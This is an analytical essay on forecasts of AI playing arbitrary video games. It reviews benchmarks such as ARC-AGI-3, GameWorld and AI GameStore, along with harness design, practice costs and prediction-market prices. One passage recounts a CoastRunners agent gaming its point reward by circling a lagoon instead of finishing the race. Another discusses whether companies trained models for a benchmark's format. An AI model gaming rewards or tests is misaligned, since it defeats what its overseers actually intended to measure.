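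The researchers tested ten board, card and bargaining games, including four they had invented so that the model could not have read about them. In nine of the games, the search program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In the five games without hidden information, it also did about as well as the same search using the true rules. It had the most trouble with gin rummy, a card game whose scoring has many steps. After 500 attempts at correction, its copy of the game still correctly predicted fewer than 80% of the moves in new games. These results do not show human-level play, because none of the opponents were people and Gemini forfeited some games by failing to give a valid move.

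Writing the copy costs almost nothing, since all the experiments in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) cost about $2 in total. In that paper, a search program using such a copy beat the language model 29–1 at Connect Four. But a program can still play badly with a copy that passes every test, because the sample games used in the tests may never reach the positions that decide a match.

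For this forecast, a copy of the game is useful mainly because it can run faster than the original. If the original runs only at normal speed, an AI could practise for a thousand years of game time in a fast copy, then play the match in the original. It would have to check the copy against the original regularly, because a player trained in a faulty copy tends to learn tricks that work only there.

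Other projects have the model write a program that plays the game, rather than the game itself. *AutoHarness* (2026) did this for 16 one-player text games, using the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning in three games, worse in five, and equally well in eight. Once written, they cost almost nothing to run, while testing two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

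Games that keep moving are harder. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a modest open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, with up to eight one-minute attempts per run. Between attempts, the model studied screenshots of what had gone wrong and revised its program. On average, the best attempt in a run got 47.8% of the way to the goal, and 27.8% of runs reached it. Taking the best of four runs for each task raised these figures to 65.2% and 44.7%.

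An eight-minute budget is far from unlimited practice, and the improvement from extra runs suggests that more practice would help. It would not help every program, since some kept refining an approach that could not work. The study has no human scores, so it cannot show how many of these programs would match a mediocre player.

Qiu and colleagues also tried something close to Alexander's description. They had GPT-6 Astra build a simulator of Stack, a game about dropping blocks onto a tower, and train a small player in it. The player's average height in the real game rose from 1.75 to 3.25 layers, out of a possible 30. The task was possible, since a hand-written program finished the simulated tower in 14 of 16 games with the same three-second delay. But the reinforcement learning in the simulator lasted only 128 updates, a tiny amount by the standards of DQN or AlphaZero. The experiment shows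 that a leading model can set up such training with little human help, but it hardly tests what a lot of practice would achieve.

*From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes PlaySmith, a system that combines a copy of a game written in code with a player written in code. From six recorded rounds of a browser game, a language model writes one program that tracks the objects on the screen, another that predicts their movement, and a third that chooses moves by testing them with the second program. With one model, this cut the time per decision from 4.5 seconds to 0.3. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a program that can read the game's internal state, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.71 over eight games. It scored zero in one of them, *Happy Hop*, where a weaker model did well.

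Such gaps are a problem for a forecast about any computer game. In *Game2Player* (2026), coding agents failed to produce an accepted playing program for seven of the benchmark's 50 games. If a randomly chosen game were as easy as these 50, an AI might still fail about one time in seven to produce a program that could be compared with a human player.

The most impressive result with a commercial game comes from Minecraft. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon started in a random world, wrote 2,783 small programs, and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after about 27 hours. They played on Easy, using a software library that replaces the keyboard and mouse with commands. Alexander's forecast allows an API, so using the library doesn't disqualify the result. Many casual players never kill the dragon. But this was a single run, and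 the internet has more advice about Minecraft than about almost any other game.

### What blocks a random commercial game

Most games for sale have no API of the kind Alexander assumed. The few days he allowed were for adapting the AI to an existing API, and he did not say who would build the missing ones. Traders on Manifold raised a similar problem with the no-practice market. One pointed out that connecting an AI to a game takes custom software that most people could not easily set up.

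Even when a program can connect to a game, speed is a problem. A chess program can play thousands of games at once on ordinary computers, but a modern 3D game may need a graphics card for every copy and may not run faster than its normal speed. The game may also have no way to return to an earlier moment and try another move, which would rule out AlphaZero's search. According to NYU Tandon, planning systems do not carry over to modern games mainly because they lack fast, accurate simulations.

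The cost depends on how much practice the AI needs. The table shows what earlier systems' practice would cost in a game that runs only at normal speed, assuming 50 cents an hour for each copy. It excludes the cost of training the network.

| System | Practice at one game | Cost of running the game | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 39 days | $460 | 1 hour |
| Agent57's 2022 successor | 75 days | $900 | 2 hours |
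| MuZero (Atari) | 11 years | $46,000 | 4 days |
| Agent57 | 42 years | $185,000 | 15 days |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | $197 million | 45 years |

A hobbyist could afford the first two, and a company could afford any of the first four. Cost is no great obstacle if a randomly chosen game needs as much practice as an Atari game, but nobody will pay for as much practice as Dota 2 needed just to settle a forecast.

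Many games also lack a score that a machine could learn from. To train their own player, Qiu and colleagues went through 2,522 tiny browser games from an annual programming competition. They wanted self-contained games with a clear score that changed often, and only 395, about 16%, qualified. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of the western *Red Dead Redemption*. Its missions have clear endings, but it is not obvious what it means to win the whole game.

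Programmers can invent a reward in the days Alexander allows them, but a hasty choice may produce the wrong behaviour. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

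Rewards can also be too rare to find by chance. Suppose a player must make 20 correct choices in a row, each from four buttons, before scoring anything. A machine pressing at random would need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. At 15 choices per second, that would take 46,000 years, slightly longer than all of OpenAI Five's practice. Real games usually allow more than one route, and bonuses for novelty, like those Agent57 used, help a lot. A language model may help even more, because it has already learned from text that keys open doors.

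Practice creates a different problem in games that depend on talking to other people. Copies of an AI could play a game of bluffing and accusation against each other for a million rounds and develop habits that no human player would understand, and more practice would only strengthen those habits.

### Would anyone run the test?

Nobody appears to have drawn commercial games at random and let one AI practise on each without limit. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to the random draw in *AI GameStore*. They sampled 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, kept popular ones that would work as short browser games, and had a language model build simplified versions of 100. Their reasons for not using the originals included copyright, the variety of systems the games run on, and the slowness of AI models. The models they tested got no practice, so the results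 belong with the 10% forecast.

Togelius and colleagues wrote that researchers are "not even seriously attempting" to build an AI that can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. They meant an AI that learns a game as quickly as a person does. Alexander's version allows unlimited practice, which makes it much easier, but there is little sign of anyone attempting that either. A laboratory gains more from a model that learns quickly than from one that needs years of practice at an obscure game.

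The verdict would also depend on how many games Alexander drew and how many of those the AI had to master. Suppose an AI can master 60% of all computer games. If he drew one game at random, it would pass 60% of the time. If he drew ten, it would pass 63% of the time if it had to master more than half, but only 0.6% of the time if it had to master all ten.

The market for this version stood at 65% in June 2026, but few people have traded on it. Accrue lists 257 traders and a volume of about 36,000 in play money, compared with 464,000 for the no-practice market and 12.2 million for the main film market. The unlimited-practice market has "human level" in its title, which sounds stricter than "mediocre".

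The 65% price seems reasonable if Alexander requires success at a majority of games from an online shop, since most of those are small and a coding agent could now do much of the fitting and reward design. It is still probably a little high, because the AI systems with good results so far played games that somebody had chosen as suitable. About 50% would allow for that. His own 25% is easier to defend if "arbitrary" has to include long 3D adventures and games with talkative opponents, because there is little reason to expect success at those by the end of 2027.

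## A new game without practice: the evidence from puzzle games

Under Alexander's 10% forecast, an AI must roughly match a first-time player at a new game and then improve at least a tenth as fast.

The starting level is often very low. Most people crash the first time they try a realistic flight simulator, so an AI that also crashed would match them. Keeping up as people improve is harder, even with the extra time. If a person can land the plane after two hours, the AI has twenty hours to learn to do the same. Alexander did not say how long the comparison should last. A ten-minute test mostly measures how fast a player works out the rules, while a forty-hour test also measures whether the player remembers them.

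### The market's version and its price

Manifold's version is slightly stricter about skill, since the AI must play at least as well as the unpractised human, not just about as well, as in the post. Its pass mark of more than half the games is lenient, but the description also says it is fine if there are "a few games it can't learn", which suggests fewer failures than the 49 in 100 that the pass mark allows. One trader asked whether half the games on Steam would be enough, since about half of those are probably visual novels with no real gameplay.

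Traders also disagreed about how to measure improvement. In a 2025 comment on Manifold, one argued for comparing a single AI with a single person and measuring time by the game's own clock, so 60 copies of an AI that each played for a minute and shared what they learned would have used an hour. Another trader thought this sensible, but suspected that an AI would keep up with a person for about an hour and then stop improving when its working memory filled up.

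The Manifold price fell from 65% in January 2025 to 57% that December and 47% in April 2026, and Accrue listed it at 43% in June. As with the film market, the passing of time could explain nearly all of the fall. If success is equally likely in any month until it happens, a price of 65% in January 2025 implies about 45% in April 2026 and 42% in June. All these prices predate the most important results, which came between July and November 2026.

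### How a model learns a game while playing it

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays, but its context changes. The context is the screens, moves and notes that the model can use to produce its next token. In-context learning is improvement that comes from the context alone. It is possible because the model's training included many tasks in which earlier observations helped to predict what came next, so the model already has a general method for using evidence from a new game.

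The model uses prior knowledge to decide what to try first. It can guess that a long bar is a wall, for example, because walls are common in games. Good guesses and well-chosen experiments save a lot of moves. Suppose a thousand rules could explain what a button does. Finding the right one takes ten presses if each press rules out half of the remaining rules, but about 500 on average if each press rules out only one.

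The model then needs to keep what it has found. A long game produces more text than the context can hold, so the model writes notes or the harness summarises the earlier part. Once the notes contain the game's rules, the model can plan. A level that takes ten presses on five keys has about 9.8 million possible sequences. Trying them all in the game would be impractical, but a program that contains the rules can check them outside the game.

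ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra did this in a maze game with guards when it could run code. It wrote a program to find routes through the maze, added another for the rules of combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that learned each game only through its context and its own files. It tried a few actions at a time and recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out, and scripts worth reusing. Frieder trained one version of the underlying model further by reinforcement learning, but never on the test games. The best entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running on one graphics card without internet access.

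Alexander was ruling out a long period of training before playing the game. A model with a working copy of the game can rehearse a level thousands of times before making a move, and a strict judge might call this practice. But the model can build the copy only from what it has learned by playing, so the rehearsal is more like a chess player thinking about a move.

### The games and their human players

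ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test so far of whether AI can learn a new game quickly. It consists of 135 puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it.

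The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, so that knowledge of other games would help little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models. The private games are harder for both people and AI, and mostly work differently from the public ones.

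To find games that people could learn, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They got one attempt at each game, with no instructions, and had to stop after 30 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. Alexander's standard is a first-time player, not the best two out of ten, so an AI could meet it while failing many of these games.

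### How moves become a score

The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how many moves a player needs to finish a level compared with a human standard. If the standard is h actions and the AI takes a, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score as 115%, but the printed formula squares that figure too, which would make the maximum 132%.

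Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and the game's score is the weighted average. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Weight | Human standard | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 |
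| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.95, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 39.7%. The AI scored this low even though it finished four of the five levels and matched or beat the human standard on two of them.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard at the launch in March 2026 was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and a level could score no more than 100%. The foundation soon changed both rules. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, so the second-best player's score partly reflected luck. The foundation therefore changed the standard to the median of the players who finished the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, because under the old limit a player who was excellent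 on every level but one could not get full marks.

The change can greatly affect the score on a single level. If the second-best person took 20 actions and the median person took 30, an AI that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and now scores 100%. But ARC Prize put the overall effect at half a percentage point, far too little to explain what happened to AI scores later that year.

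The scoring is also much stricter than the standard in Alexander's forecast. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. If "an order of magnitude slower" means ten times as many actions, an AI could meet Alexander's standard on every level and still score zero on ARC-AGI-3. A low score is therefore weak evidence against his forecast unless one also knows why the AI failed.

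### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In the spring of 2026, the models failed to learn the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of play by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint, but it never combined these facts to paint the target pattern. In a third, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, which required the right idea. Ten times as many moves would probably not have helped, because the model kept acting on the same mistake.

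Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's page on Astra, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the adapter lets each model use its own company's memory features.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
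| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Even without the adapter, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model beat five public games that no model had beaten before. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97%. But some smaller models remained very weak. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the foundation's previous test, which uses still pictures, but only 2.55% on the games.

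With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That median covers only the people who finished the level, so it represents a better player than the typical first-timer.

An AI can get a perfect score without matching the human standard on every level. In a five-level game, an AI that gets the maximum 115% on the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the human standard on the last and still score 100%. So a model can do worse than the median person on a few levels and still score at or near the top.

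The average person's score is a better comparison for Alexander's forecast. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder, so the human average on them is probably lower. Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness would then be higher than a typical first-time player's score, and Opus 5's 30.16% in July may not have been far below it.

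### What the harness added

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes mostly from memory. OpenAI had found the problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly at games that seemed easier than its other work. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

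The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. After fifty moves, it no longer included the beginning of the game, when the model had probably done most of its experiments.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. In September, the adapter gave Astra the same two features. It cut Astra's total text use by 49% on the games Astra solved with both harnesses.

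Astra's results at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory was the main problem. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, which suggests that Astra did not need to reason much before each move once it could remember its conclusions. In the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%), possibly because it then put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

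Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, as distinct from software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The same distinction makes sense for deciding what counts as outside help in Alexander's forecast. He gives programmers a few days to connect the AI, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is closer to testing a person who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to rely on a notepad.

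Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one public game without help, but 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which is software designed around particular games. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. Most of the skill in the first result came from the people who had written a strategy that happened to suit that game.

Other harnesses are more general. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this scored 99% on the public games in July, two months before Astra. This suggests that the older models could already have learned these games if they had been made to keep careful records. The result is slightly inflated, however. When Opus 4.8 scored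 below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it too and the better score counted, whereas a first-time player gets only one first attempt. The harness's designers could also study the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### Did the companies train for the test?

The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since its launch, so a company could have trained a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility in July. Anthropic had not explained the improvement, and Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became known.

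The main evidence came from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on a particular kind of puzzle.

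Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. He expected progress on new kinds of puzzle to follow the same pattern as coding tests, where models first mastered the famous benchmarks and then became more widely useful.

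Both accounts can be true, and Alexander's wording does not forbid this sort of training. His AI can use what it has learned from other games, just as a first-time player may have spent years on similar ones. But if a model learned ARC-AGI-3 quickly because it had trained on thousands of coloured-grid puzzles, its 100% score is good evidence of how it would do on the next coloured-grid puzzle and much weaker evidence of how it would do on a farming simulator.

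### Seventy games made of text

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability with 70 new games made of short strings of characters, usually on a single line. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player's bridge is too short to cross a barrier, and the player has to find out that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. Many of the games have a creative mode for experiments.

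At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. Battleday and colleagues recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some people played for more than an hour, so the players were not typical of people trying a game for the first time. The researchers did not publish an average human success rate.

Opus 5 was the best of the eight models that played all 70 games, winning 50, while the small model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Counting the best model on each game, AI won 57 games overall but only 9 of the 20 in the two hardest of the seven tiers. The researchers assigned games to tiers by how hard AI found them, so the top tiers were bound to contain its failures. Opus 5's 50 wins out of 70 are a fairer summary of what a single model could do, and would be above the market's pass mark of one half if typical first-time players did no better.

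More elaborate harnesses did not help on the hardest games. One of them, Prime Agent, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but in the top two tiers it did no better than Opus 5 with basic software. This supports the view that scores on ARC-AGI-3 overstate how well models learn in general. But the basic software already kept the models' reasoning from one move to the next, and the loss of that reasoning was the main fault that better harnesses had fixed in ARC-AGI-3. The tests also ended in August, before Astra came out.

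Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games without help, and 69 when given a short description of each game's rules. It could evidently plan well enough once it knew the rules, but had trouble discovering them. On levels that both Gemini and people finished, Gemini took an average of 46 steps and people took 49. ARC Prize noticed a similar pattern in its own games, where a leading model that understands how a game works usually needs about as many moves as a person, or fewer.

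Battleday and colleagues also turned five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, but it finished every level of all five text games in about as many steps as people took. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones used for the 0.4% score, and the text version kept Gemini's reasoning as well as removing the grid, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that seeing the grid was not what held models back, since they could succeed with the same grid when given the right strategy. Even so, Gemini was much better at learning rules than its 0.4% score suggested.

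### What these puzzles leave out

ARC Prize does not describe Astra's result as human-level general intelligence, and it acknowledges that the games are narrow. They are turn-based, so nothing happens until the player acts, and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a fixed goal, unlike a city-building game, where players choose what to build. A commercial game may differ in all these ways and also put players under time pressure.

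The puzzles are also short. People had at most half an hour for each, so the results show how quickly AI learns at the start but provide little evidence about whether it would still be improving after a weekend. Compaction may become a weakness in a long game, because each summary can lose details. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative for its coding agent, which lets the agent keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. Faisal reports that a paper using a similar idea, in which the model uses code to search a full record of the game, won first place among the papers in the foundation's 2026 competition.

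The puzzles are harder than most commercial games in one respect, because those games usually explain the controls, tell the player what to do, and make a key look like a key. Gemini's jump from 18 wins to 69 suggests that such help makes a large difference to an AI. In an early example from an ordinary turn-based game, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and the model may have known a lot about the original.

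### Forecasts that relied on the March scores

ARC Prize now says that action efficiency still separates people from brute-force methods, but not from the leading AI models. In March 2026, AI scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and it was reasonable to conclude that AI was years away from learning a new game like a person. The creators of ARC-AGI-3 took the scores as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. They also expected people to stay ahead on action efficiency, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration.

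Extending the trend would not have helped much. Between 25 March and 9 July, the best score rose by about 7.3 percentage points, from 0.5% to 7.78%. At that pace it would have reached 100% in early 2030, but Astra reached 99.9% eight weeks after 9 July. Extending the odds instead of the percentage would have worked better. The odds rose about seventeenfold over the same period, from 1:199 to about 1:12, and at that rate the score would have passed 50% around 10 October. Astra passed 50% on 2 September, even with the standard harness.

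The percentages were a poor guide because they didn't show how close the models were to succeeding. A model that has almost worked out a game's rules and one that has no idea of them both score close to zero, because neither finishes the later levels. When the first model improves slightly, it finishes the game in about as many moves as a person, and its score jumps. Squaring the efficiency score makes the jump larger, and so did a harness that made models forget their earlier conclusions.

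By April, three Claude agents that trade on Manifold under a joint account had put the no-practice forecast at 30 to 40%. They gave two main reasons, that AI was too slow for real-time games and that rapid learning in new environments was "an open research problem". The second reason is now much weaker. Suppose a trader at June's price of 43% had given AI a 60% chance of learning new games fast enough, and a 72% chance of coping with everything else if it did. DiG-bench and Witness are reasons not to raise the first figure to 100%, but 85% seems fair, which would bring the forecast to 61%. Someone who had reached Alexander's 10% by multiplying 20% by 50% would move to about 43% after raising the 20% to 85%. ARC-AGI-3 is little reason to change the second figure in either case, since its games wait for the player to move.

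## Ordinary video games, played against the clock

Unlike in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, in a shooter or a flight simulator the enemy keeps firing or the plane keeps falling while the player thinks. Many popular games also require fine control, a sense of three-dimensional space and hours of play.

### A frame every 33 milliseconds

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba in browser games that kept running during each step. The models took between 2.4 and 6.4 seconds per step, long enough for a game running at 30 frames per second to draw 72 to 192 frames.

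People usually take about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, so the faster model was roughly ten times slower than a person.

In a running game, an obstacle might appear 1.5 seconds before it hits the player. A person who reacts in 0.25 seconds has 1.25 seconds left to time the jump. A model that takes 2.4 seconds to respond presses the key 0.9 seconds after the crash. Starting a new copy of the model on every frame would not help, because each answer would still be 2.4 seconds out of date. The model could plan several jumps ahead if the obstacles came at regular intervals, but planning ahead won't work against an opponent who changes direction.

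Some methods that improve a model's play also slow it down. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the larger model its last two moves and screenshots, its time per step rose from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds, but its play hardly improved.

One way around the delay is to have a model write a program that reacts in its place. In the *Game2Player* project, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote such programs at a cost of $10.80 per game, and they then played in real time for 13 cents an hour. Having the model choose every action itself cost $54.70 per hour of play, and the game had to pause for each decision. However, the programs received the positions of visible objects as data instead of having to find them in the picture, and the coding agent could revise a program after it failed.

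### GameWorld and its two students

GameWorld consists of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and a copy of *Minecraft*. Players get the rules and controls and may take up to 100 actions per task. The software normally pauses the game while a model chooses an action. It reads the result from the game's variables, so nobody has to judge the play.

The human standard comes from two computer science postgraduates. One, who had never seen the games, completed 55.3% of the tasks. The other, who had studied the rules and practised the controls, completed 77.1%. The novice fits Alexander's idea of a first-time player, but one student is a very small sample. The limit of 100 key presses or clicks also makes this an odd test of a person, because someone playing *Pac-Man* could use them up in a minute.

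In the original tests, Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 21.2% of the tasks. The models did badly at some of the simplest games, such as *Breakout* and *Stack*, where success depends mostly on acting at the right moment. They had trouble judging when to act even though the game was paused to give them as much time to think as they wanted.

Oddly, the two Alibaba models did slightly better when the games kept running, completing about 16 to 17% of the tasks, compared with 12 to 14% in the paused version. The limit on actions probably explains this. In the paused version, 100 actions of up to half a second each amount to less than a minute of play. At 6.4 seconds per step, 100 actions last nearly 11 minutes, which gives even a clumsy player more chances to make progress. A fair real-time test would limit every player's time instead of the number of actions.

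### A better memory for pictures

Software has raised GameWorld scores substantially. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps every frame of a game in its original form. A model normally processes a picture once and later has only a compressed record of it. With VISTA, the model can call up any earlier frame, enlarge part of it and read the exact colours. The model also keeps two files of notes, one about the game in general and one about the current situation.

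With a basic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 40% of GameWorld's tasks. With VISTA, it averaged 63.3% over three runs, which is above the novice's score and below the expert's. VISTA contains nothing written for a particular game, so the improvement did not come from programmers solving the games.

There are two reasons for caution. GameWorld's games are public, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol may have trained on them. VISTA also relies on the game waiting while the player looks through old screenshots, and a player who did that during a real-time gunfight would lose.

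Han and colleagues also tested the method on three-dimensional versions of the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, with the rules unchanged. The score fell from 99 to 84, and the model needed more than twice as many actions. It could evidently still understand the games, but a flight simulator would also require it to handle three dimensions at speed.

### Two minutes with an unfamiliar game

AI GameStore, the set of 100 simplified commercial games, has the human standard closest to Alexander's. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online, with an average age of 39, and gave each ten games at random. They played each game once, for two minutes. These were ordinary adults playing a game for the first time, but two minutes of play shows their initial skill and very little about how fast they improve.

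The harness paused the game after every second so that the AI models could choose their actions for the next second. The median person's score was set to 100. The best model in early 2026 scored 8.5, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play.

That figure makes the models look further from Alexander's standard than they were, because it is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Suppose an AI matched the median person in two-thirds of the games and failed completely in the rest, where the lowest possible score is 1. Its overall score would be:

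100^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 21.5

Such an AI would clear the Manifold market's pass mark. The real models were still well short of this, scoring below 1% of the human median in 30 to 40% of the games and mostly between 10% and 30% in the others.

With VISTA, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 120, 149 and 140 in three runs through the ten public games. This is a large improvement, but a geometric mean can also overstate performance. A single game can score up to 10,000, so an AI that reached this limit in one game and scored 72 in each of the other nine would average 118, despite doing worse than the median person in those nine. The public games are also the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data. A run through the 90 private games would be much better evidence.

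### Fifteen people in real time

PlayerBench, the test set from *Game2Player*, has 287 tasks in 50 web games. Its human standard is the average score of 15 people who had not played the games before. They played in real time with the same instructions as the models and completed 51.8% of the tasks overall, including 76.5% of the easy ones and 11.8% of the very hard ones.

The table shows the share of tasks completed in both tests. The games waited for all the AI players.

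| Player | GameWorld | PlayerBench |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 77.1% | – |
| First-time players | 55.3% (one person) | 51.8% (15 people) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA | 63.3% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | about 49% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 47% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | about 44% | 39.0% |
| Game2Player-9B | 29.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed about four-fifths as many tasks as people did. The pauses helped it, but the limit of 100 steps probably hurt it. The programs written for the project took a step about every 0.46 seconds of play. If the models' steps were about as long, they had about 46 seconds of play per attempt. The median human attempt lasted about a minute on easy tasks and six minutes on very hard ones. Nobody has tested how well the same models do with six minutes.

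An average also doesn't show how many games the AI played as well as people did. A player who is slightly worse overall may still be as good in nearly half the games, so the best models may already be close to the market's pass mark in small web games that pause while they choose a move.

### Agents trained on play

The other technical route is to train a network on examples of play. In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that sees the screen and follows instructions in 3D games. According to Popular Science, the company presented it as a step towards learning 3D games the way people do, including games it wasn't trained on.

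The three Claude agents with a joint account on Manifold supplied the figures that traders have discussed. They reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for its predecessor. They called its play in two unfamiliar games strong but gave no percentage. They also said it struggled with long tasks and precise movements and had a short memory. Each task was to follow an instruction, which is easier than deciding what to do next.

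NitroGen, from the chip company Nvidia and academic partners, learned from 40,000 hours of recorded human play in more than a thousand games. It turns the screen image directly into controller inputs without writing out any reasoning, so it can react much faster than a language model. Luo and colleagues group it with SIMA 2 as an agent that can carry what it has learned from one commercial game to another. Its developers reported that, after further training on a game outside its original training, it completed up to 52% more tasks than the same network trained from scratch. This shows that experience of other games makes practice more effective, but it doesn't show that the agent can play a new game well without practice.

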